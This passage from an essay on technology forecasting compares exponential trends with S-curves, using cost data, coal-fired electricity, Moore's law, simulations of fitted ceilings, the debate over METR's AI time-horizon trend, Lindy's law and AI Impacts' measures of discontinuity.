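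Technologies that improve faster also tend to be less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

### Why the S-curves do not show up

Most of the studies above follow a function, such as storing information, through many successive designs. They can therefore find straight lines even though the physical limits in Foster's account are real and suggest S-curves.

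Phthalic anhydride, whose production from naphthalene stopped improving after 1958, is among the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data. Its cost fell by almost 8% a year on average over 18 years. The chemical figures come largely from a book published in 1972, so the series probably covers much of the period when naphthalene research was achieving nothing. Producers could still lower the price, which was what buyers cared about, by switching to orthoxylene or building larger plants. A plot of the product's price may therefore show a steady decline even when a plot of one process's yield shows a ceiling in the same industry and years.

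Magee and colleagues make a similar distinction. They conclude that Moore's law better describes data from various designs, and that experience curves (Wright's law) may suit a single design in a single factory. Singh and colleagues point out that the shape also depends on which products the analyst plots. Successive generations of one product can form an S-curve, while the record-setting products from a whole domain form a straight line. As with the three hypothetical technologies A, B and C, the line continues only if new designs arrive on time.

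The type of metric matters too. In his 2008 talk, Magee recommended ratios of output to input, such as watts per kilogram or bits per second per dollar. Bits per second per dollar can rise because the equipment carries more data, costs less to make, or is replaced by a cheaper kind that does the same job. When engineers run out of ways to improve one side of the ratio, they can often work on the other, whereas the top speed of an aircraft can rise only if some aircraft flies faster.

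Performance measured as a ratio can still reach a limit. Magee gives the example of machines that become more cost-effective as they get larger. No one will build a wind turbine ten kilometres high, so improvement that depends on increasing size must eventually stop. When the ratio improves as components shrink, as it does with transistors, the limit may be much further away.

Steadily falling unit costs don't prove that the underlying engineering improves at a steady rate, because costs also depend on things besides technical performance. A factory's unit cost can fall because wages or profit margins fall, and a product can improve while its price stays the same. Farmer and Lafond mention television sets, whose quality rose greatly over the period.

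### Series that flatten and technologies that are missing

Some series in these collections flatten, and the statistics lend some support to critics of the straight-line pattern. Nagy and colleagues report that exponential fits ranged from very good to rather poor. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in trend. In their hindcasts of more than eleven years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, as would happen if some technologies were approaching a ceiling, but they caution that few of their records are long enough to show this reliably.

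Farmer and Lafond also found stronger evidence against a general S-curve. Their forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record behind each forecast from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as a constant rate would imply. If most technologies were slowing down, the older years would overstate the current rate, and forecasts would be more accurate without them. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for longer windows, so the result provides little evidence about slowdowns that take half a century.

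A flat stretch can also mislead critics into thinking that a technology has reached the top of an S-curve. Solar electricity, for example, stopped getting cheaper in the years before 2009, when the materials for the cells became expensive. Nagy and colleagues reported that industry experts expected the rise in costs to be temporary, and it was.

The choice of technologies is a more serious problem. Lafond and colleagues state that their database comes from published experience curves and does not represent technologies in general. Researchers are more likely to publish such a curve when costs have fallen. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 technologies because the evidence of improvement was too weak. These included crude oil, refined cane sugar, gas-fired power and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year over 20 years of data.

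This selection used each technology's complete record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. In 1970 no one knew that nuclear power would fall in the discarded group. A technology picked at random from the original 66 had about a one in five chance of showing no clear improvement, and the published error bands do not account for that possibility. The chance may be higher for technologies that never produced a long record.

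Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis many times with a random half of the technologies and got similar results. This rules out a few unusual cases as the source of the pattern, but resampling cannot correct for technologies missing from the database. The patent-based estimates cover far more technologies, but they are based on 30 measured domains that researchers chose partly because the data existed. The hindcasts are therefore good evidence about technologies that have already improved for a decade or more, and much weaker evidence about new ones.

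### Coal-fired electricity

The cost of electricity from coal fell for most of a century and then stopped falling. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs this cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006 by tracking each of its components separately.

The earliest power plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. Average American efficiency grew more than tenfold over the next 80 years, then stayed at 32% to 34% for half a century. The path resembles an S-curve with a well-understood ceiling. The steam cycle in current designs cannot exceed about 46% efficiency, and losses in boilers, turbines and other equipment take away three-tenths of that. Engineers could raise the limit with hotter steam at higher pressure, but this requires expensive materials for a small gain. The best plants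 reached 40% in the 1960s, and average efficiency in Europe and Japan kept rising after the American average had stopped, so economics as well as physics set the American plateau.

AI Impacts finds a similar pattern in data on steam-powered plants from 1920 to 1970. Progress paused for five years from 1933 and again from 1943 before stopping in 1960. A forecaster in 1964 could have cited the two recent pauses as evidence that progress would resume.

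Among the other components, the cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. The price of coal fluctuated without a trend. McNerney and colleagues argue that this is normal for a traded commodity, because traders would profit from any predictable fall in price until their trades removed the opportunity. While efficiency was rising, each unit of electricity needed less coal, so fuel costs fell. Once efficiency stopped rising, the price of coal limited how far the price of electricity could fall.

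Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the total cost of coal-fired electricity. Even if everything except the fuel became free, the cost could fall only by a factor of about 2.5. If engineers also doubled the plants' efficiency, the total factor would be five, with little room for further improvement. At 10% a year, solar modules improve by a factor of five in about 16 years.

The coal case weakens the claim that output per dollar has no built-in ceiling. Thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity, cannot exceed 100%. Electricity per dollar has no such maximum, but it still stopped improving because one of the inputs never became cheaper. Magee's preferred metrics exclude constraints from natural resources, so the coal case does not count against the generalised Moore's law, but this exclusion also narrows the law's scope. Before extending the trend,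 a forecaster has to ask how much of a product's cost is raw material.

Defenders of the law can also reply that the relevant function is generating electricity, and that solar power has continued the progress coal began. This may be correct in the long run, but American fuel costs per unit of coal-fired electricity stopped falling around 1970, and Farmer and Lafond could not describe solar and nuclear power as roughly equal in cost until the mid-2010s. This delay of about four decades is longer than most of the records in the large studies.

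### Information technology over a century

Computing, data storage and communication deviate upward from a straight line. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined data stored per unit volume, data transmission speed and calculation speed, along with a version of each that takes cost into account. Five of these six series begin in the nineteenth century, and all six include only record-setting devices. The storage series runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks.

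The doubling time became shorter in all six series, and statistical tests rejected a constant rate in each. Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve whose doubling time falls by the same amount each year. If the doubling time is four years now and shrinks by 0.05 years annually, it reaches zero in 80 years, when the formula gives infinite performance. Since that is physically impossible, growth of this kind has to end or change before then. The uncertainty was too large to give a useful date.

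Other descriptions fit the data about equally well. One is a pair of exponentials, with a slower rate at first and a faster one later. This did better than the curve with shrinking doubling times in five of the six series, by a standard criterion that penalizes extra constants, but the differences were too small to show which description is right. The economist William Nordhaus had found a break of this kind in computer speed around the Second World War, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. On that interpretation, the rate is constant within each era, and forecasters have to recognize when a new era has begun.

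A rate measured over a whole century would have been too low for recent decades. Nagy and colleagues concluded in 2013 that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over short periods. This acceleration is even harder to reconcile with a single S-curve than with a straight line, because a logistic curve never bends upwards on a logarithmic axis. Magee fitted a logistic curve to the data that Gordon Moore had used in the 1960s and obtained a ceiling below 10,000 components per chip. By 2008 the actual figure was about a billion.

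Moore's law may have helped chip manufacturers coordinate, but a shared target can't explain why exponential improvement is so widespread. Some people regard the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy because manufacturers planned their research around it, in which case the straight line would reflect their target more than the technology itself. Magee replied that calculation had been improving at a similar pace for about 50 years before Moore's forecast. The other technologies in his 40 cases also improved exponentially, even though their developers had no famous forecast to follow.

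### Two predictions from 2008

Magee ended his talk with two predictions, which he described as the kind one might make by extending exponential trends. The first was that solar power would be better than oil for generating electricity in many applications by about 2020. The second was that capacitors, which store energy in an electric field, would be better than batteries in many applications by about 2015 and in almost all of them in about 30 years.

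The solar prediction came true early. A barrel of oil contains about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of heat, which a plant that is one-third efficient turns into about 570 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2020, when the pandemic pushed the average price of oil down to about $42 a barrel, the fuel alone cost more than 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Farmer and Lafond report that a solar developer in Dubai had already won a contract at 6 cents in 2014, when oil was much more expensive. This comparison uses solar power from a very sunny place and leaves out overnight storage, but Magee had claimed only that solar would be better in numerous applications.

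The capacitor prediction has fared badly. By 2015, capacitors were used in machines that have to absorb or release energy within seconds, such as some buses that recover braking energy. A generous reader could count these as "numerous applications". But batteries dominated phones, laptops and electric cars then and still do, and they now also store electricity for the grid. Commercial supercapacitors, the highest-capacity type, hold about 5 to 10 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 250 for a good lithium-ion cell. Even starting from 10 watt-hours per kilogram, capacitors would have to improve about 31% a year faster than batteries to match them by 2038.

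The number of years until one technology catches up with another is the logarithm of the gap between them divided by the difference between their growth rates. The price of oil has no long-term downward trend, so the solar forecast depended mainly on one well-measured rate. Batteries were also improving, so the capacitor forecast depended on a small difference between two uncertain rates. With a 25-fold gap, capacitors need 32 years to catch up if their yearly growth rate is higher by 0.10, and 64 years if it is higher by 0.05. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about the date by decades even if both technologies followed straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

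## Why early data rarely reveal a ceiling

People who extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale usually agree with their critics that it will eventually bend, but disagree about when. Critics who want to name a date need to estimate the ceiling, and they usually do this by fitting a logistic curve to the measurements so far. This works well once a technology is past its inflection point, but long before then, the measurements contain almost no information about the ceiling.

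### How much a distant ceiling changes the data

Rearranging the logistic formula and taking logarithms gives

ln P(t) = ln A + kt + ln(1 − P(t)/C)

Here A is C·exp(−kt₀), so the first two terms describe a straight line. The ceiling bends the line only through the last term, which is close to −P/C when performance is far below the ceiling. A technology at 1% of its ceiling therefore performs about 1% worse than a pure exponential would. If the ceiling were twice as high and performance were the same, the shortfall would be about 0.5%.

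The table compares three logistic curves that start at 1 and initially double every two years.

| Ceiling | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.0 | 506 | 970 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 31.9 | 929 | 7,662 | 9,906 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.0 | 1,023 | 31,728 | 511,856 |

In year 10 the highest curve is 3% above the lowest, and in year 40 it is 512 times as high. The difference a forecaster could detect in the first ten years is even smaller than 3%, because an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate can stay within 1% of the lowest curve at every yearly measurement from year 0 to year 10.

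Estimating the ceiling requires measuring how far the growth rate has fallen. The growth rate is k(1 − P/C), so the ceiling C equals current performance P divided by the fractional fall in the growth rate from k. On the lowest curve, performance is 31 in year 10 and the growth rate has fallen by 3.1%, which gives a ceiling of 31/0.031 = 1,000. Measurement errors that make the fall look like 6% reduce the estimate to about 500, while errors that make it look like 1% raise it to 3,100. If the growth rate seems not to have fallen at all, the fitted curve has no ceiling.

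### Moore's forecast and the logistic alternative

In 1965 Gordon Moore plotted the number of components on computer chips made since 1959 and saw a roughly straight line on logarithmic paper. He extended it from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975, a doubling every year. The forecast was roughly right, and in 1975 he lengthened the expected doubling time to two years.

Moore could have chosen a logistic curve instead of an exponential. Magee fitted one to Moore's data and got a ceiling of under 10,000 components per chip. Chips on Moore's line would have passed that ceiling in about 1972, and judging by the chips of 2008, it was too low by a factor of at least 100,000. Such an estimate rests on little evidence, because a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 is only 0.6% below the exponential at 64 components.

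The slower doubling after 1975 could have misled a forecaster in a different way. On a logistic curve, growth at half the initial rate means that performance has reached half its ceiling. With 65,000 components per chip, the forecaster would have put the ceiling at about 130,000, but the industry was nowhere near a limit.

Magee chose an industry already famous for outlasting predictions of its end. His refit shows that a fitted ceiling can be far too low, but one case can't establish how often this happens or whether fitted ceilings are too high just as often.

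### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

A simulation can test how well early data reveal a ceiling, because the researcher knows the true ceiling. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) added random errors of roughly 10% to the early values of a logistic curve with a known ceiling. He repeated this 10,000 times for each stage of growth, each time fitting a new logistic curve to 50 yearly measurements and comparing the estimated ceiling with the true one.

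When the measurements stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of its true value, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 20% to 55%. The inflection point was ten years away, but the median estimate was seven. The underestimates persisted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the climb. Estimates of the initial growth rate were nearly unbiased, so a typical forecast stayed close to the true path for some years and then levelled off too early.

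According to Wagenvoort, early data rarely reveal a ceiling because many combinations of ceiling and inflection date fit them almost equally well. He suggests that this also partly explains Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

The results depend heavily on how the forecaster measures the gap between the curve and the data. The figures above come from a method suited to errors that grow in proportion to the quantity measured. Wagenvoort also tried ordinary least squares in the original units, which treats an error of ten units as equally serious whether the true value is 20 or 2,000. The median estimate rose to 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates now ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling.

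He proposes a correction that uses the more reliable estimates. The forecaster fits a logistic to the real data and keeps its growth rate and noise level, then generates many artificial series with the same growth rate and noise and a known ceiling. The forecaster cuts these series off at different stages, fits a logistic to each, and finds the stage at which the fitted inflection point is as far from the last measurement as it is in the real fit. The forecaster then divides the real ceiling estimate by the average ratio of estimated to true ceiling at that stage. In simulations that stopped at 5% of the ceiling, this raised the median estimate from 40% to about 100% of the true ceiling, but it also widened the spread, with the middle half of the estimates falling between 60% and 125%.

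The correction works only if the random errors are described correctly, and it works less well when they are large. Wagenvoort applied it to the world's solar capacity and to electric cars' share of sales and of the total fleet. For solar capacity, the corrected projection is about 9,000 gigawatts in 2030, compared with 1,852 in 2024. But the estimated noise in that series was five times the level in his main simulations, and the car series had only 15 yearly values, so he presents the projections as illustrations of the method.

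These series all measure adoption or growth in the amount installed. The correction assumes an S-curve, so it can't show that a performance metric also has a ceiling. The underestimation should still occur for any performance metric that follows a logistic curve, because the algebra is the same.

Adding information about past S-curves narrows the range but leaves it wide. Elsewhere in the thesis, Wagenvoort uses 120 historical growth records to guide the fit, and his 90% range for the world's solar output in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 36.

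### METR's series on AI

The most heated current dispute over a fitted ceiling is about METR's time horizons. A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, but a time horizon can keep growing as long as there are longer tasks to test. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded time horizons for several leading models. The last column below shows the doubling time that each pair of neighbouring values implies.

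| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success | Months per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.0 |

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview at a minimum of 16 hours, its limit for reliable measurement.

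METR's original data, published in March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and later estimates of the overall trend are faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In January, METR (2026) revised its tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, equivalent to 17-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that revision, gives a more cautious estimate of tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth a year.

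The uncertainty about individual models is larger still. According to Lee, METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little left with which to set an upper bound. He concludes that the recent speed-up could be a statistical artefact. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

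*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the series to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

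An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the series would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Other critics question how relevant the tasks are to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group of METR's peers, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that success half the time is a low standard, and that METR's chart for 80% success has the same general shape at much lower levels. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's figures for its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that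 OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied.

Naam's comparison covers only a few months at one company, but it suggests that AI could improve at different rates on self-contained tasks and on everyday research. If so, a ceiling estimated from METR's series would apply only to the kind of task METR uses.

### The sigmoid of February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's data to argue that growth may already be levelling off. They fitted a logistic S-curve with three adjustable constants to results for the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR had fitted an S-curve to earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future.

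The choice of scale explains much of the result. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 50% overestimate counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid by minimizing the squared error in minutes. With Lee's values, a 50% overestimate is an error of 2 minutes for GPT-4 and 90 minutes for GPT-5. The squared errors are 4 and 8,100, so GPT-5 counts about 2,000 times as much as GPT-4 and about 130,000 times as much as GPT-3.5.

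The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Five minutes is 3% of GPT-5's horizon but longer than GPT-4's entire horizon, so a curve can score well on this measure and still be badly wrong about every model released before 2024. The sigmoid's three constants depend mostly on the eight models released in the 14 months from September 2024.

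Those models gained a fairly steady number of minutes per month, and a logistic curve is straightest around its inflection point. The best logistic fit in minutes was therefore likely to place the inflection point among those models, whether or not growth was about to slow.

METR's errors in minutes clearly grow with the horizon. Its range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 61 hours wide, about 900 times GPT-4's entire horizon. Logarithms therefore suit the data better than squared error in minutes, which is sensible when every horizon is measured with about the same error in minutes. Wagenvoort simulated this mismatch, and it produced his widest spread of estimated ceilings. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two curves by their error in minutes is unfair, because METR fitted its exponential on a different scale.

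#### A product of sigmoids

Ge and colleagues also propose an explanation for growth that looks exponential and then stops. They treat an AI model's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. If each follows its own S-curve, rapid progress in the second can hide a slowdown in the first.

Their theorem covers a simplified version with n components whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α units of time apart:

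f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − nα)

Here x is time, α is at least 2, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Well before its inflection point, each component grows at a rate of about 1 per unit of time, and well after it the component hardly grows at all. The growth rates of the components add up, because their values multiply. With three components, the total growth rate is about 3 at first, then 2, then 1, then 0. Ge and colleagues prove that the product grows like exp(nx) before time zero and stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself after the last inflection point. In between, it roughly follows

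exp(−(α/2)(n − x/α)²)

which bends steadily downwards on a logarithmic axis.

The theorem is mathematically correct, but it fits METR's series poorly, because the growth of such a product can only slow down, while METR's trend has sped up by most estimates. Ge and colleagues fitted a more flexible version to data, in which reasoning multiplies basic ability by 1 plus an S-curve. That factor starts near 1 and can make total growth speed up before it slows down.

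The plateau also depends on the number of components, n, being fixed, whereas new technologies kept arriving in the earlier example of successive S-curves. Ge and colleagues accept this and leave it to experts in the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

They fitted the two-part model to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks, so the objection about squared minutes doesn't apply to it. This fit put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The paper therefore gives two inflection dates, a year apart, for the latest source of progress, both from the same data.

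Ge and colleagues list further limits. They judged every curve on the data used to fit it, and their models have more constants than METR's exponential. They did not test the assumption that the effects of the two technologies multiply, and other factors, such as better data, may need separate components. Their stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. In the abstract, they are less cautious and write that the data do not support exponential growth. A later version for a machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, replaces the question in the original title with an assertion and also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

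#### Models measured after the fit

A logistic curve stands at half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 appeared two months after the inflection point of the simple sigmoid, with a horizon of about three hours, and the curve passes close to the recent models. Its ceiling therefore can't be much above six hours. (METR's revision of its tasks changed some of the values, so this limit is approximate.)

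GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve, and Claude Mythos Preview at least sixteen. The lower end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is five hours, so that model alone doesn't rule out the curve. The two Claude results together make the ceiling very hard to defend.

METR's original trend also did badly, but its forecast was too low rather than too high. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's three hours would have produced a horizon of about 5.4 hours by February 2026, less than half the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubling every four months would have produced 8.5 hours. METR's range for Opus 4.6 includes both figures, so this measurement can't show which doubling time is right.

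The two-part model has been tested for a much shorter time, because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and levelled off only after that. In November METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues that adds much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, it found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that requires judgment. METR's staff asked the models to design new tests of AI systems and considered none of the results useful. The update does not support a general plateau, but four or five months is too short to rule one out.

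### How long an unexplained trend might last

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists forecasts that predicted a bend too early, starting with the sigmoid of February 2026. The list also includes United Nations projections of birth rates and repeated forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to level off. Alexander chose these examples because they failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed. He also describes the record for aircraft speed, which did level off.

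For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law as the default. On this rule, a trend that has lasted T years will last at least s more years with probability

T/(T + s)

The formula assumes only that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life, so the fraction of that life already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted T years will last at least s more only if its total life is at least T + s years, which means that the fraction already over is at most T/(T + s). The probability of that is also T/(T + s).

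Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%. The chance of at least seven more years is 50%, and of at least 21 more years 25%. Seven more years is therefore the median, though Alexander writes that such a trend will continue that long "on average". The mean is infinite because the formula assigns so much probability to very long durations.

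The result depends on when the trend began, which the rule does not specify. If the relevant trend is the faster growth in time horizons since the start of 2024, it was two and a half years old in mid-2026, and its chance of ending within two years was 44%, twice Alexander's figure. The rule gives the chance of a change but not its direction, so one could also say that the seven-month trend has already ended, because growth became faster.

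The assumption that people ask at a random moment is also doubtful, because they tend to ask how long a trend will last after it has become impressive or when they see the first signs of trouble.

Other reasonable assumptions give different answers. If trends end by accident, with the same chance every year, their age doesn't help predict how long they have left. The periods of progress in AI Impacts' data lasted 20 years on average. A constant risk that matches this average gives any trend about a 10% chance of ending within two years, whereas Lindy's law gives 22% for a seven-year-old trend and 5% for a forty-year-old one. If each gain instead uses up part of the distance to a physical limit, the risk of ending rises with age, as the risk of death does for people, and a long record of progress is a reason to be cautious about expecting more.

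American coal plants are an example of rising risk. Their average efficiency had been improving for about 80 years when it levelled off around 1960. Under Lindy's law, the chance of at least two more years of progress was then 98%. This doesn't refute the rule, since every trend has a similar moment just before it ends. But engineers knew the limits of the steam cycle, and a forecaster who relied on the age of the trend would have ignored that knowledge.

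### Limits that come from outside the data

Alexander reserves his default for cases of true ignorance, and many forecasters would say that AI isn't such a case. They know roughly what data centres cost to build and how much electricity they need. They therefore don't have to infer a limit on money or power from a slight bend in the performance data, which avoids the problem with fitted ceilings.

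Suppose, for illustration, that the largest AI project costs $1 billion, that this cost triples every year, and that nobody will ever pay more than $1 trillion. The cost would reach that limit in 6.3 years. It would reach a limit of $100 billion in 4.2 years and a limit of $10 trillion in 8.4 years. A forecaster can therefore be uncertain about the limit by a factor of 100 and still know within about four years when spending must stop tripling.

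*METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training accounted for a sizable fraction of spending on computing power.

Suppose total computing power grows fourfold a year, while the part used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold. Reinforcement learning's share of the total then grows 2.5-fold a year, rising from 5% to 50% in about two and a half years. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total. A forecaster can predict this slowdown while the performance data still follow an exponential.

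Data are harder to treat this way. Alexander notes that researchers keep finding new ways to generate training data when existing sources run short, and nobody knows how long they can continue. Progress may also depend less on spending than the argument assumes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports on METR's 11-week investigation of the AI company Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself, mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. One company's index over one year can't rule out future bottlenecks, but the finding weakens any forecast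 that depends on spending alone.

A limit on one input also doesn't have to stop the output. The clock speed of personal computer processors rose from about 5 million steps per second in 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000. Within a few years it levelled off at around 3.5 billion, because faster chips produced more heat than designers could remove at a reasonable cost. An engineer in 2000 who understood heat could have forecast that plateau, but would have been wrong to forecast one in calculations per second, which kept rising because manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip.

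A limit on AI spending would remove the growth in performance that comes from larger budgets. Better methods could keep performance growing at a lower rate, which is a straight line with a gentler slope on a logarithmic axis. Known limits on money and power are therefore good evidence for an eventual slowdown, but anyone who predicts a ceiling also has to explain why methods would stop improving.

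## When early jumps can be left out of a forecast

To extend a log-linear trend, a forecaster needs today's level of performance and its growth rate. A sudden jump in a technology's early years can distort the estimate of that rate. There are four arguments for leaving such a jump out. Early records are sparse, so an apparent jump may only be a gap in the data. Few people were working on the problem, so a single project could move the record in a way that is unlikely in a mature field. The jump is tiny compared with today's performance. Today's performance also already includes whatever the jump added, so only the current growth rate matters for the future.

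### A tenfold jump in year 2

Suppose performance starts at 1 and grows by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, or about 26%, for 20 years. In year 2 it also jumps tenfold. Steady growth adds two orders of magnitude and the jump adds one more, so performance in year 20 is 1,000. If growth continues at the same rate without another jump, performance will reach 10,000 in year 30.

The simplest way to estimate the growth rate uses only the endpoints. Performance rose by three orders of magnitude in 20 years, or 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. Extending that rate for ten more years gives about 31,600, which is 3.2 times too high. The random-walk model described earlier averages the yearly changes, which gives the same rate, so both methods count the jump in full.

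Least squares fits a line to all the measurements by making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If the measurements are evenly and closely spaced, a jump of J orders of magnitude, a years into a record of T years, raises the slope of the fitted line by

6Ja(T − a)/T³

The jump in year 2 adds 0.027 to the estimated growth rate, bringing it to about 0.127. When a jump comes near the start of a record, nearly all the measurements lie on the same side of it, so it raises the fitted line more than it tilts it. A jump in the middle tilts the line most, because it raises the second half of the record above the first.

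| Method | Growth rate with the jump in year 2 | Ten-year forecast | Growth rate with the jump in year 10 | Ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints only | 0.150 | 3.2 times too high | 0.150 | 3.2 times too high |
| Least squares | 0.127 | 1.9 times too high | 0.175 | 5.6 times too high |
| Only the years after the jump | 0.100 | correct | 0.100 | correct |

All the forecasts in the table start from the true level in year 20. Extending the least-squares line itself gives a worse forecast, because the line is already above the data by year 20. With the jump in year 2, that forecast is 2.8 times too high. Least squares is also not generally better than using the endpoints, because a jump anywhere between about year 4 and year 16 distorts the least-squares slope more than the endpoint slope.

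Starting the record just after the jump removes the error completely, but it leaves fewer years from which to estimate the growth rate. The loss of precision is small if the jump came early. By the random-walk formula, dropping the first 2 of 20 years widens the error band of a ten-year forecast by about 2%, whereas dropping the first 15 widens it by about 41%. If the growth rate was the same before and after the jump, the forecaster can keep the older years and leave out only the change in the year of the jump.

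The example also shows that a jump's small size in today's units is a poor reason to leave it out. In year 2 performance rises from about 1.6 to 16, and those 14 units are only 1.4% of the level in year 20. But without the jump, performance in year 20 would be 100 instead of 1,000. On the forecaster's logarithmic scale, the jump accounts for a third of the progress in the record, and its size there doesn't shrink over time.

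The claim about today's level is much better, because the logarithm of future performance is the logarithm of today's performance plus the growth rate times the number of years ahead. A past jump can therefore make the forecast wrong only by distorting the estimated growth rate. This assumes that no further jumps are coming and that the forecaster has measured the current rate. Evidence from real technologies is needed to tell whether these conditions usually hold.

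### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts searched systematically for jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would predict, and measures its size in years. In its example, a metric had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

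AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if, in the researchers' judgement, the new value is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

Measuring a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate can give strange results early in a record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) counts a balloon's ascent to 4,000 metres in 1784 as 1,032 years of progress. The researchers used the average rate between the previous record and an earlier one, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Before balloons, people had spent centuries sending objects only slightly higher. If the researchers treated the earlier trend as a straight line, the 1,032-year figure implies that the record had been rising by no more than about 4 metres a year.

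The score therefore depends on how slow earlier progress was as well as on how high the balloon went. A balloon that reached 7,280 metres in 1803, less than twice as high as the earlier balloon, scored 1,693 years. Pellets launched in 1957 were 864,000 kilometres away a day later, nearly 5,000 times the height a V-2 rocket had reached in 1944, but they scored only 35 years because rockets had already made the trend very steep.

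The balloon jumps disappear when mountain climbers are counted. AI Impacts (2022) repeated the exercise for the highest altitude reached by a person and included climbers, whose records replaced those of the early balloonists. In that series, the only jump of more than ten years since 1800 is the 23-year jump from Yuri Gagarin's space flight in 1961.

### Large jumps late in a record

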